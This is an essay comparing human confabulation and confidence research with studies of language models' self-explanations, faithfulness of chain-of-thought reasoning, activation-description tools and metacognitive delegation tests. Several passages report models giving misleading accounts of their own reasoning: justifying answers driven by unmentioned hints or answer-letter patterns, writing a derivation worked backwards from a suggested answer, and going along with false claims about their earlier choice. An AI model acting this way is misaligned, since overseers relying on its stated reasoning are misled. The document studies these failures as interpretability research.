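Patient J.W.'s drawings show how easily an observer can mistake shared control of a hand for shared understanding between the hemispheres. When one hemisphere received "bow" and the other "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and he never drew a hot dog.

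Pinto and colleagues answer that patients have little reason to develop secret signals, because in everyday life they move their eyes and both hemispheres see everything. They add that a cue probably carries no more than one bit, enough to settle one yes-or-no question. But an earlier patient, L.B., could name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, and choosing among eight digits takes three bits. He took longer to name larger digits, and he admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Response times could reveal the same strategy in Pinto's patients, but Volz and colleagues point out that the 2017 study did not report them for spoken answers.

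This dispute has a limited effect on the chicken-claw test. Cues work best when the patient has a short list of possible answers, but P.S. was asked an open question. Volz and colleagues note that in the 2017 experiment on location, information about an object's position crossed between the hemispheres but information about its identity did not. Still, some information about the snow might have reached P.S.'s left hemisphere. A forced choice would have tested this better than asking "why?". If he had been able to pick snow over sand and grass as the reason for the shovel, he would have told his false story about the shed despite having some access to the right reason.

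All of this evidence comes from very few people. Researchers have closely studied fewer than a dozen split-brain patients, and those patients differ in which connections they have left. Surgeons now seldom perform the full operation. De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence can't settle whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two.

One patient, DDC, took part in both of Pinto's studies. In 2023 he judged whether two briefly shown shapes were the same. When there was one shape on each side of the centre, he did no better than chance, but he gave his highest confidence rating on 52% of trials. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance but gave that rating on only 21% of trials. He said the task was easier with a shape on each side, as it is for most people, because those shapes were nearer the centre of view. His confidence seems to have reflected which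 arrangement is normally easier rather than how well he was doing.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known experiment behind Nisbett and Wilson's argument about healthy people, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position. They instead cited differences in quality that did not exist.

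Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual explanations with an effect found only across a group. If four of five shoppers who chose an end pair chose the one on the right, two or three of the five would probably have chosen it even without any influence from position. So nobody can say that position caused any particular shopper's choice. The shopper who mentioned a finer knit was wrong about the stockings, but may have accurately reported what seemed to matter at the time.

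*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a second limit, drawn from work by Ericsson and Simon. People can often report information they were attending to during a task, but explaining why they reached a decision requires a further inference, which can introduce errors. A shopper might therefore correctly report what they looked at but be wrong about why they chose it. A later analysis of 94 studies supports this distinction. Thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, whereas asking people to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in how they performed.

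### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues got around Smith and Miller's objection by recording each person's decision before asking for the reasons. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. For the rest, they explained, often in detail, why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Johansson's group called this choice blindness. A year later, the group compared the explanations of swapped and genuine choices and found few systematic differences in the language.

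Wu ran a version with text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair, as paid raters do to produce training data for models. On four trials, the page that asked for a reason showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. People objected on 9% of the 200 swapped trials. One person had picked a reply that linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

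Both experiments may underestimate what people notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said they had not chosen the reply. By a looser standard, 40% of participants showed some awareness, and nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a later questionnaire. Some justifications matched the original reply instead of the one on the page, so those people had kept some memory of their real reasons. Wu also cites a 2025 study in which pupil responses suggested that people had registered swaps they didn't report. Like the cautious observer in the blindsight debate, people may need more evidence to object than to notice, especially when they trust the experimenter.

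Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain–computer interface to test how much people rely on their own evidence. Misleading feedback about a decision influenced people's reports most when their internal evidence was weak. People seem to combine what they remember of a decision with what they are told about it. This fits the finding that people detect more swaps when they care about the subject. On moral questions, they noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

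Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, but not that their explanations of real choices are false. The similar wording of the two kinds of explanation makes it reasonable to suspect that they are, but a true account and an invented one can sound alike. Šekrst and Geld draw the safer conclusion that an explanation's coherence is not evidence of its accuracy.

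### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then tried the same trick on fifteen language models from eight developers. Each model read two replies, chose one and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu thanked it for preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. In a second condition, the model's first answer contained only the letter of its choice. In a third, Wu stated the choice correctly but argued that the other reply was much better and told the model to reconsider.

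| What the first answer contained | What the next message did | How often the model went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and reasons | Misstated the choice | At most 1.5% in nine models, 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| Choice only | Misstated the choice | Significantly more often in four models, near zero in six |
| Choice and reasons | Pressed the model to change its mind | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |

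Removing the reasons raised DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statement from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's summary states that acceptance rises from near zero to over 50%, but that describes this one model. One of the fifteen models became less likely to accept the false statement.

These results can't be compared directly with the human ones, because the model's first answer stayed in its context, the text it reads before replying. Johansson's participants had to rely on memory, but a model can find the letter B in the transcript, as could anyone else who read it. Catching the mistake is therefore not evidence of privileged access, even in the nine models that nearly always caught it. Failing to catch it is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 went along with the false statement while the letter was still in its context, so it may have been agreeing out of politeness or not checking.

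The third condition instead measures whether a model changes its recommendation under pressure, which it can do without being mistaken about what it chose before. Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was "weak", meaning that the model had disagreed with the human rater. That disagreement doesn't measure how strongly the model preferred its choice.

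Editing the transcript would be closer to swapping the photographs. Lindsey did this with Claude in the study that introduced the test for injected thoughts. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that point, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The text was the same both times, so Claude's judgement about whether it had meant the word must have depended on its internal state. The reason it gave was still invented, because Lindsey had written the word.

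### Schoolbook addition

Researchers can compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer, even though a model has no obvious counterpart to the two hemispheres. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and together these led to 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case in which a model leaves out the shortcut it used.

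The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output. They drew the graph from a substitute model, built to imitate the original using parts that people can interpret, so a path in the graph is only a hypothesis about the original. To test a path, they changed the original model and checked whether its answer changed as predicted. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" feature active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" one, the model answered "Sacramento".

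Claude's account of its addition is what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying the one and presumably very few of the method it actually uses. An observer who knew only the question and the answer would have given the same explanation. But "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method that justifies the answer. Someone who remembers that 7 times 8 is 56 might respond by showing how to work it out. A researcher could test whether the model misunderstood the question by asking it to choose between a description of carrying the one and a description of the method it used.

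### Reasoning written before the answer

P.S. gave his reason after pointing, but many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They can use that text to produce the answer, so the reasons they state can be real causes of it. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating such reasoning as a faithful explanation.

- Changing a step should be able to change the answer. If the model reaches the same answer after someone reverses a step, the step was irrelevant.
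- The answer must depend on the reasoning, and not on some other factor that the reasoning covers up.
- The text must include every important cause, though not every internal computation.
- The steps must follow sound standards of reasoning.

The last condition is debatable, as Barez and colleagues partly concede. A model might reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately.

Several experiments have found reasoning that fails the other conditions. In one, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that option in new questions, and biases of this kind cut accuracy by up to 36% on a set of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever option they had picked.

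Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, though they would often have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Anthropic traced a model's internal computation on a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but it had worked backwards from 4. It found that an intermediate value of 0.8 would lead to that answer, then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it.

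Models can also get the right answer after a wrong step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. A person who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

These failures differ in how badly they mislead. The trigonometry derivation describes a process that did not take place, while a reply that leaves out a hint may be true but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava warn that tests that check whether a model mentions a hint can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that even a modest amount is dangerous where people rely on the reasoning. By their count, 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on it as an account of what the model is computing.

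A model's written reasoning does sometimes affect its answer. Šekrst describes a method that erases the information in a single reasoning step from the model and measures the effect on its answer. Only some steps affected the answer. Another study Šekrst cites found that the answer depends more on the written reasoning when the problem needs more computation and when the model has been trained specifically to reason. The written reasoning may therefore matter least for easy questions with a hint, which these tests usually use.

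### Descriptions that pick out a state without explaining it

If a model's own explanations are unreliable, researchers could try to translate its activations into words directly. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in 2026, does this with two adapted copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Its attempt is ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that bring ĥ close to h. The score is

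fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can do well on this score by picking out the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that makes two claims about a state: that it responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. The second is the explanation, and one could delete it, or replace it with a false one in similar words, without lowering the score much.

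Anthropic's own measurements fit this argument. When its researchers removed single claims from the descriptions, removing a true claim raised the error more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim that was related to the text also raised the error more than removing an unrelated one, so a false claim can improve the score if it is close to the truth. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training, though it should have fallen if the score properly penalized them. All the claims in this test were about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it.

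Anthropic's researchers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other methods. In one test, the description of a state suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the state from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the state, but the evidence comes from changing the model's activations, and the reconstruction score alone would not have provided it. They add that these tests are hardest where the tool would be most useful, such as in finding a goal that a model conceals, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

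Their paper is an argument and does not measure how often the explanatory parts are wrong. The tool is also more like an unusually well-equipped observer than a self-report. A separately trained copy reads one activation from one layer, after the event, and it learned its style of description from summaries written by another model.

### Models that report how they weigh their options

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) found much better explanations in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make many kinds of decisions, such as choosing between flats, loans or holidays. For each kind, they drew random weights that determined how much each attribute should count. A flat's value was then

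value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …,

where each a is an attribute, such as natural light or quiet surroundings, and each w is its weight. The models learned from examples of choices that followed these weights, and the examples never stated the weights themselves. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers were far from perfect, but they matched the weights that the models had learned much better than guesses would have.

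Nisbett and Wilson's account can't easily explain this. Most people would guess that a buyer wants natural light, but a model trained to apply random weights might have learned to give light little weight or even to avoid it, so general knowledge about buyers would not help the model report what it had learned.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for some of the decisions. The models' reports on other decisions also improved, including decisions they already knew how to make, which the researchers had not shaped. For those, the researchers inferred the weights from the models' choices. The effect was wider than Ferrara or Izawa and colleagues found when they trained models to name emotional states or compression levels. But common sense could help more with the decisions the researchers had not shaped, since a model's ordinary preferences probably resemble people's.

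A model could still give accurate reports without consulting the process that makes its choices. While learning to choose quiet flats, it might also have learned the statement "I value quiet", much as it would learn a fact about someone else. The report and the choice would agree because both came from the same training. Or the model might imagine a few choices and infer its weights from the results, as people do when they picture two holidays to find out which they want. A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by changing one weight inside the trained model, with no further training, and asking again. If the choices changed and the report didn't, the model was repeating something it had learned.

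### A wrong reason, or no access to the right one?

A single false explanation can't show that someone has no access to their reasons. The shed story is false whether or not any information about the snow reached P.S.'s speech. In Wu's study, some people justified a swapped reply with details from the original. Their account of the reply in front of them was wrong, but they still had information about their real choice. To show a lack of access, a researcher has to change the real cause, keep everything else the respondent can observe the same, and find that the explanation doesn't change.

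Plunkett and colleagues varied the cause by drawing the weights at random, and the models' reports varied with it. A model that overstated every weight by a third would give wrong numbers but still have access to its reasons. By contrast, Qwen's answer of "apple" hardly depended on which concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Nobody has yet made this comparison for addition. Researchers could train one copy of a model to carry digits as schools teach, leave another with its usual shortcuts, and ask both how they add. If both gave the same description, it would contain no information about the method, and the copy that carries digits would be right only by luck.

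The figures for hints need a similar comparison. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a hit rate, the share of cases in which it mentioned a hint that had influenced it. If it also credited a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had made no difference, its admissions would be no evidence of influence. If it almost never did so, they would be good evidence, and it might have failed to mention the hint in the other 75% because it applied a strict criterion. The hint is visible in the prompt, so anyone who reads it can guess that it had some effect. To show privileged access, the model would have to distinguish hints that influenced it from hints that didn't better than another reader of the same text could.

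## What do disorders of confidence show about self-monitoring?

A person who can't explain an answer may still have a good sense of whether it is right. Psychologists test this sense by asking people to rate their confidence after each answer and checking whether the ratings are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. People with brain injuries, Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia can lose this sense. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, link this loss to poor engagement with treatment.

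### Being right, being confident and telling the two apart

Metacognitive bias is a mismatch between a person's overall confidence and their accuracy, while metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has neither. The forecasts match the long-run frequency but don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a quiz player who has both, getting 60% of the answers right but claiming to be 90% sure of every right answer and 80% sure of every wrong one. The player is far too confident, but the ratings separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

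To measure sensitivity, researchers can count "I'm sure" as a hit after a right answer and a false alarm after a wrong one, or use graded ratings to calculate an AUROC. Being generally confident or cautious doesn't affect the AUROC. But *The future of metacognition research* points out that it still depends on how well the person does the task. Someone who guesses every answer can't know which guesses were lucky, however good their self-monitoring is.

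Fleming and Lau apply this point to Kruger and Dunning's finding that the people who do worst on a test overrate themselves the most. Weak performers should give less reliable ratings even if they monitor themselves perfectly, because they have less evidence to monitor. A single overall rating, such as "how good is your memory from 1 to 10?", can't show whether weak performers also monitor themselves badly or just dislike giving themselves low marks.

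### Meta-d′ and a worked example

In 2010, Brian Maniscalco, Hakwan Lau and colleagues introduced a measure that controls for task performance. It compares a person with a hypothetical ideal respondent, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer. Researchers calculate the d′ this respondent would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings, and call that value meta-d′. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 for an ideal respondent.

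Suppose a stimulus is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each one produces evidence x. The evidence follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2 for the left and +d′/2 for the right. The respondent answers "right" when x is above zero, and says "sure" when x is more than a distance k from zero in either direction. An ideal respondent then says "sure" on these shares of right and wrong answers:

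sure when right = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

sure when wrong = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2).

The table shows three respondents with a d′ of 1.5. A and C are ideal, with k at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for C. B says "sure" as often as A, but B's ratings follow the pattern of an ideal respondent with a d′ of only 0.6.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Says "sure" | 57% | 57% | 85% |
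| Says "sure" when right | 65% | 60% | 89% |
| Says "sure" when wrong | 29% | 46% | 70% |
| Right when sure | 88% | 82% | 81% |
| Right when unsure | 63% | 72% | 55% |
| Meta-d′ | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Meta-d′ / d′ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

An ideal respondent with a d′ of 0.6 would get only 62% of the answers right. B gets 77% right, so B has much better evidence for choosing answers than for judging them. In Fleming and Lau's terms, B loses 60% of the evidence on the way from the answer to the rating. C loses none but is more willing to say "sure". B and C are right about equally often when they are sure, so someone who looked only at those answers would miss this difference.

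The ratio doesn't show why B loses evidence. It would be lowered by extra noise in the confidence judgement or by a threshold for "sure" that drifts from trial to trial. Researchers could not separate these two possibilities in GY's yes/no answers either. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a person experiences nothing. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who hallucinates targets would have vivid experiences but score badly, because they would be confident and wrong.

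The method also assumes that every trial is about equally hard. If some questions are obviously harder than others, a respondent can earn a high score by being less sure of the hard ones, without monitoring anything internal. Psychologists can adjust the stimuli to keep difficulty steady, but question sets for language models usually mix easy and hard items.

### Brain damage that impairs confidence but not performance

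Fleming and colleagues used the ratio to study seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. The comparison groups were 11 patients with damage to a temporal lobe and 19 people with no brain damage. All the patients had undergone surgery for epilepsy or a tumour at least six months earlier.

In the perception task, participants saw two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. The computer adjusted the difference in dot number to keep the task equally hard for everyone. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied from each pair. After every choice in either task, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

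| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on dots | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence on dots | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Meta-d′ / d′ on dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Meta-d′ / d′ on words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients judged the dots as accurately as the other groups and were about as confident overall, but their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers only about half as well as it should have. For words, their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers normally. The difference from healthy people on the dots was clear, while the difference from the temporal lobe group was borderline statistically significant.

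If one general monitor judged every kind of answer, damage to it should have impaired confidence judgements in both tasks. The result is therefore evidence for at least partly separate monitors. But it is a single dissociation, so the explanation may instead be that judging one's perception is more demanding than judging one's memory. Fleming and colleagues think this unlikely because both tasks required the same kind of choice and rating. They also mention patients with parietal damage whose confidence in their memories changed although their memories were as accurate as before. If such patients could judge their perception normally, that would complete a double dissociation.

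Seven patients are also too few to settle which area matters, especially because their damage extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, link monkeys' judgements about their memory to another part of the prefrontal cortex, so the front of the brain may serve more than perception.

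### A disputed attempt to disrupt confidence in healthy people

Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly suppress activity in one part of the cortex. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied them to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 20 healthy people, on both sides of the head and further back than the area in the lesion study. Participants said whether a square was to the left or right of a diamond, and whether they had seen the shapes clearly. The researchers adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. After the pulses, meta-d′ minus d′ fell by about 0.4 compared with a sham treatment. People still identified the shapes as well as before, but their clarity ratings were a poorer guide to whether they were right.

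Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried twice to reproduce this in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. In place of the sham, they stimulated the top of the head, so that participants in the control condition also felt real pulses. The first experiment began with 90 people in five groups and kept 53 for analysis. The changes in the prefrontal and control groups differed by only 0.06, in the opposite direction from the original finding. The second experiment kept 17 of 27 people. The researchers looked for anyone who got worse after prefrontal stimulation but stayed the same after control stimulation, and found no one.

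The argument since then has mainly been about the people Bor and colleagues excluded. They dropped anyone with a hit or false-alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, because the function z becomes very steep there. For example, z changes by 0.27 when a person's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, but by only 0.025 when it rises from 49% to 50%. One or two stray answers at these extremes can therefore greatly alter the estimated meta-d′. The same rule would also have excluded 13 of the 20 people in the original study.

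When Bor and colleagues put the excluded people back into their first experiment, they found a significant difference in the same direction as the original finding. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) argued from simulations that the exclusions had not been needed to prevent false positives, and that the full data supported that finding. Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Ruby et al* that a measurement that no longer tracks what it should does not belong in the analysis, whatever its effect on error rates. They added that the difference came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group, and that it disappeared when they estimated meta-d′ by two other methods.

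Their reply weakens the case for an effect but does not show that there is none. Only 12 people remained in the prefrontal group of the first experiment, and when they combined both experiments, the evidence for no effect barely reached the usual threshold. The pulses may also have been too weak.

Later studies have not settled the matter. Bor and colleagues cite work by Rahnev's group in which prefrontal stimulation improved people's judgements of their own accuracy. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* reports that such judgements about faces depend on the lateral prefrontal cortex. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022) preregistered another test in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*. Their results, published in 2023, again failed to reproduce the original effect with ordinary figures, though illusory figures gave a different pattern. The lesion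 study is better evidence than the stimulation studies that damage can impair confidence and spare performance.

### Does confidence use the same evidence as the answer?

In a first-order model of confidence, a single sample of evidence determines both the answer and the rating. For the ideal respondents in the example, the probability that the chosen answer is right is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|)),

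where |x| is the distance of the evidence from zero. This is never below 50%, so such a respondent could never think "I just got that wrong". Yet people often realise that they have pressed the wrong key as soon as they have done it.

Fleming and Daw proposed a second-order model in 2017. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes it as a monitoring process that is coupled with the process that produces the answer but distinct from it. The monitor uses the answer the person gave and its own sample of evidence, which is related but not identical to the sample used to produce the answer.

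For example, suppose both samples have a d′ of 1.5 and independent noise. A person answers "right", but the monitor's sample is −1, which points to the left. Based on that sample alone, the odds that "right" is correct are e^(−1.5), or 0.22 to 1, a probability of 18%. But the answer itself is also evidence, because this person's answers are correct 77% of the time, which is odds of 3.4 to 1. Multiplying the two odds gives 0.76 to 1, or 43%. The person now suspects a mistake, though less strongly than the monitor's sample alone would justify.

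In this model, adding noise to the monitor's sample lowers meta-d′ but not d′, which fits the results from the prefrontal patients. However, a first-order model whose threshold for answering "sure" is unsteady also fits those results. Fleming and colleagues themselves suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex may help keep such thresholds steady.

The difference between first-order and second-order processing matters for language models because a first-order model can produce perfectly informative confidence ratings directly from the evidence about the task, without representing its own state. High metacognitive sensitivity therefore doesn't prove second-order processing.

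### Choosing when to pass a question on

Models are trained on human writing about being sure and unsure, so their stated confidence may only imitate it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided this problem by adapting tests designed for animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a hard trial. Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

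In the Delegate Game, a model first answered a set of difficult questions. Later it saw each question again and either answered it or passed it to a teammate whose record it had seen. The goal was to get the highest team score. A model that can use its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it tends to get wrong itself.

Many models did this, but only slightly. Ackerman calculated the correlation between their choices and whether their earlier answers were right, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as a question's topic and length. This partial correlation was never above 0.3, out of a maximum of 1.

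Part of the weakness comes from the evidence available to the models rather than from how they used it. The probability a model assigned to its chosen answer separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Ackerman therefore ran a second analysis that replaced the models' accuracy with their uncertainty, measured as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers and low when one answer dominates. The highest correlation rose to nearly 0.5. Newer models did better on both measures, but their improvement on the entropy measure is more convincing. On the accuracy measure, a model could improve just by having a more reliable signal, much as Kruger and Dunning's better performers might.

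The models also relied heavily on features of the questions. Where Ackerman had the data, these included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Such cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. But nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance, so they led the models to delegate questions they should have kept. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

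With good self-monitoring, a team should have outscored either member alone, because each would answer the questions it knew best. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models lost points for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. OpenAI's models were reluctant to pass questions on, even to a much better teammate. This resembles a strict criterion for passing more than a lack of information.

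Ackerman's second game tested whether a model could anticipate its own answer. The model saw a question it had already answered, with the answer removed. Ackerman told it that the answer had been wrong and asked for a different one. In comparison runs, he told it only that the answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers about half as much as a model that knew its first answer would have. Other ways of changing an answer, such as choosing at random, picking something implausible or becoming more erratic, could not explain the results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of multiple-choice questions.

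### Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

If one's own answer counts as evidence, seeing it again should raise confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* by hiding models' earlier answers from them. This is impossible with people, because they remember what they said. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. The advice agreed with its first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

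The table shows how often the model changed its answer, averaged over the kinds of advice.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When its answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. It was also overconfident by about 21 percentage points, although it had received no new information about the city. The model was not just copying the visible answer, because when the researchers planted a wrong answer in a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers.

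Kumaran and colleagues compare the effect to Fleming and Daw's account. But if the model had treated its own visible answer purely as evidence, it should also have given some weight to an answer from a model of similar size, and it gave none. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the difference to a drive for self-consistency. The effect doesn't show privileged access, whatever its cause, because the model learned from the prompt whose answer it was, and changing that text removed the effect.

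When the answer was hidden, the model's initial confidence still predicted how often it would change its mind. This seems to be better evidence of self-monitoring, but simple resampling would produce a similar result. If a model gives one option a probability of 80% and answers twice at random in that proportion, it will switch away from that option 20% of the time. At 60%, it will switch 40% of the time. The model doesn't need to assess its confidence in either case. Ackerman's delegation choices are better evidence, since passing a question on is a different act from answering it. Models could still make these choices when they chose only whether to answer or delegate, so competition between the possible answers and the option to delegate does not explain the result.

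The model also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 63%. When the model's own answer was hidden, its confidence shifted on average about 2.6 times as much as it should have. A shift of that size would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Patients with anosognosia make the opposite mistake of giving too little weight to evidence that they are wrong.

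### The state behind the answer, or the look of the question?

Human confidence also relies on cues. Fleming and colleagues describe a widely held view that people infer how well they are doing from cues such as how quickly they responded or how easily a memory came to mind. These cues are facts about the person's own processing, whereas anyone can observe a question's length or the obscurity of its subject. Confidence that relies only on such features of the question is not self-access, even if it predicts errors well.

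On the latitude questions, Gemma got about three quarters right, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88. An ideal respondent with similar accuracy would reach only about 0.73 if every question were equally hard. Gemma exceeds this figure without monitoring itself better than the ideal respondent. Some cities must be easier than others, and part of its score may come from recognizing which ones. One way to remove this advantage is to ask the same question many times and check whether confidence is higher on the runs that produce the right answer. The answer itself could still be a clue, so the test also needs an observer, such as a second model that rates the same questions and answers.

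Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, report that difficulty ratings from more than 20 models predicted each model's own errors at close to chance. They call this "metacognitive blindness", but the models were rating how hard exam questions would be for students, and were given the correct answers, so the test did not measure self-knowledge. A model could correctly rate a question as hard for students and still predict that it would answer correctly itself.

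It is unclear, in both people and models, whether self-monitoring is one general ability. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* warns that people who do well on two tasks may appear to judge themselves well on both only because good performance raises many of the usual measures of self-monitoring. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* finds that, even when performance is taken into account, the link between self-monitoring in different domains varies with the tasks. The timing of a judgement may also matter, since Fleming and Dolan (2012) suggest in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* that judging an answer after giving it and predicting success beforehand depend on different parts of the prefrontal cortex.

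Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions. This does not establish a general ability, because two separate abilities can be equally weak, and few models showed evidence of self-monitoring on all four sets of questions. For a more direct test based on the lesion study, researchers could disable the components that link a model's confidence to its accuracy on factual questions, confirm that it still answers them as well as before, and then measure whether its confidence still tracks its accuracy on reasoning questions.

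## Where does the comparison with patients mislead?

When researchers disable part of a model to find out what its confidence depends on, they borrow a method from neuropsychology along with its assumptions, such as that the patient once had the missing ability, means what they say and is conscious. These assumptions usually don't need stating for patients, but researchers can't make any of them about a language model.

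### No earlier, intact awareness

A neurologist who diagnoses anosognosia knows that the patient could once tell whether an arm had moved. Theories such as the comparator account try to identify what broke. When Qwen2.5-7B doesn't report that Ferrara has altered its activations, that doesn't mean anything broke. The model may never have been able to detect such changes, just as people can't sense their own blood pressure.

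Developmental disorders, in which a child never acquires an ability that other children do, are a closer parallel than brain injury in adults. *Commentary on Thomas*, a reply to an article on developmental disorders, agrees that researchers should not uncritically apply reasoning developed for brain-injured adults to these disorders. But even a developmental disorder is a departure from a norm, and there is no population of models with normal self-awareness to use as a norm.

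Post-training can't simply have removed Gemma3-27B's ability to report injected concepts, as an injury might remove a patient's ability, because the base model's reports of injections were no better than guesses. Post-training can still look like an injury because the post-trained model reported far more injected concepts once researchers removed the direction that produces refusals.

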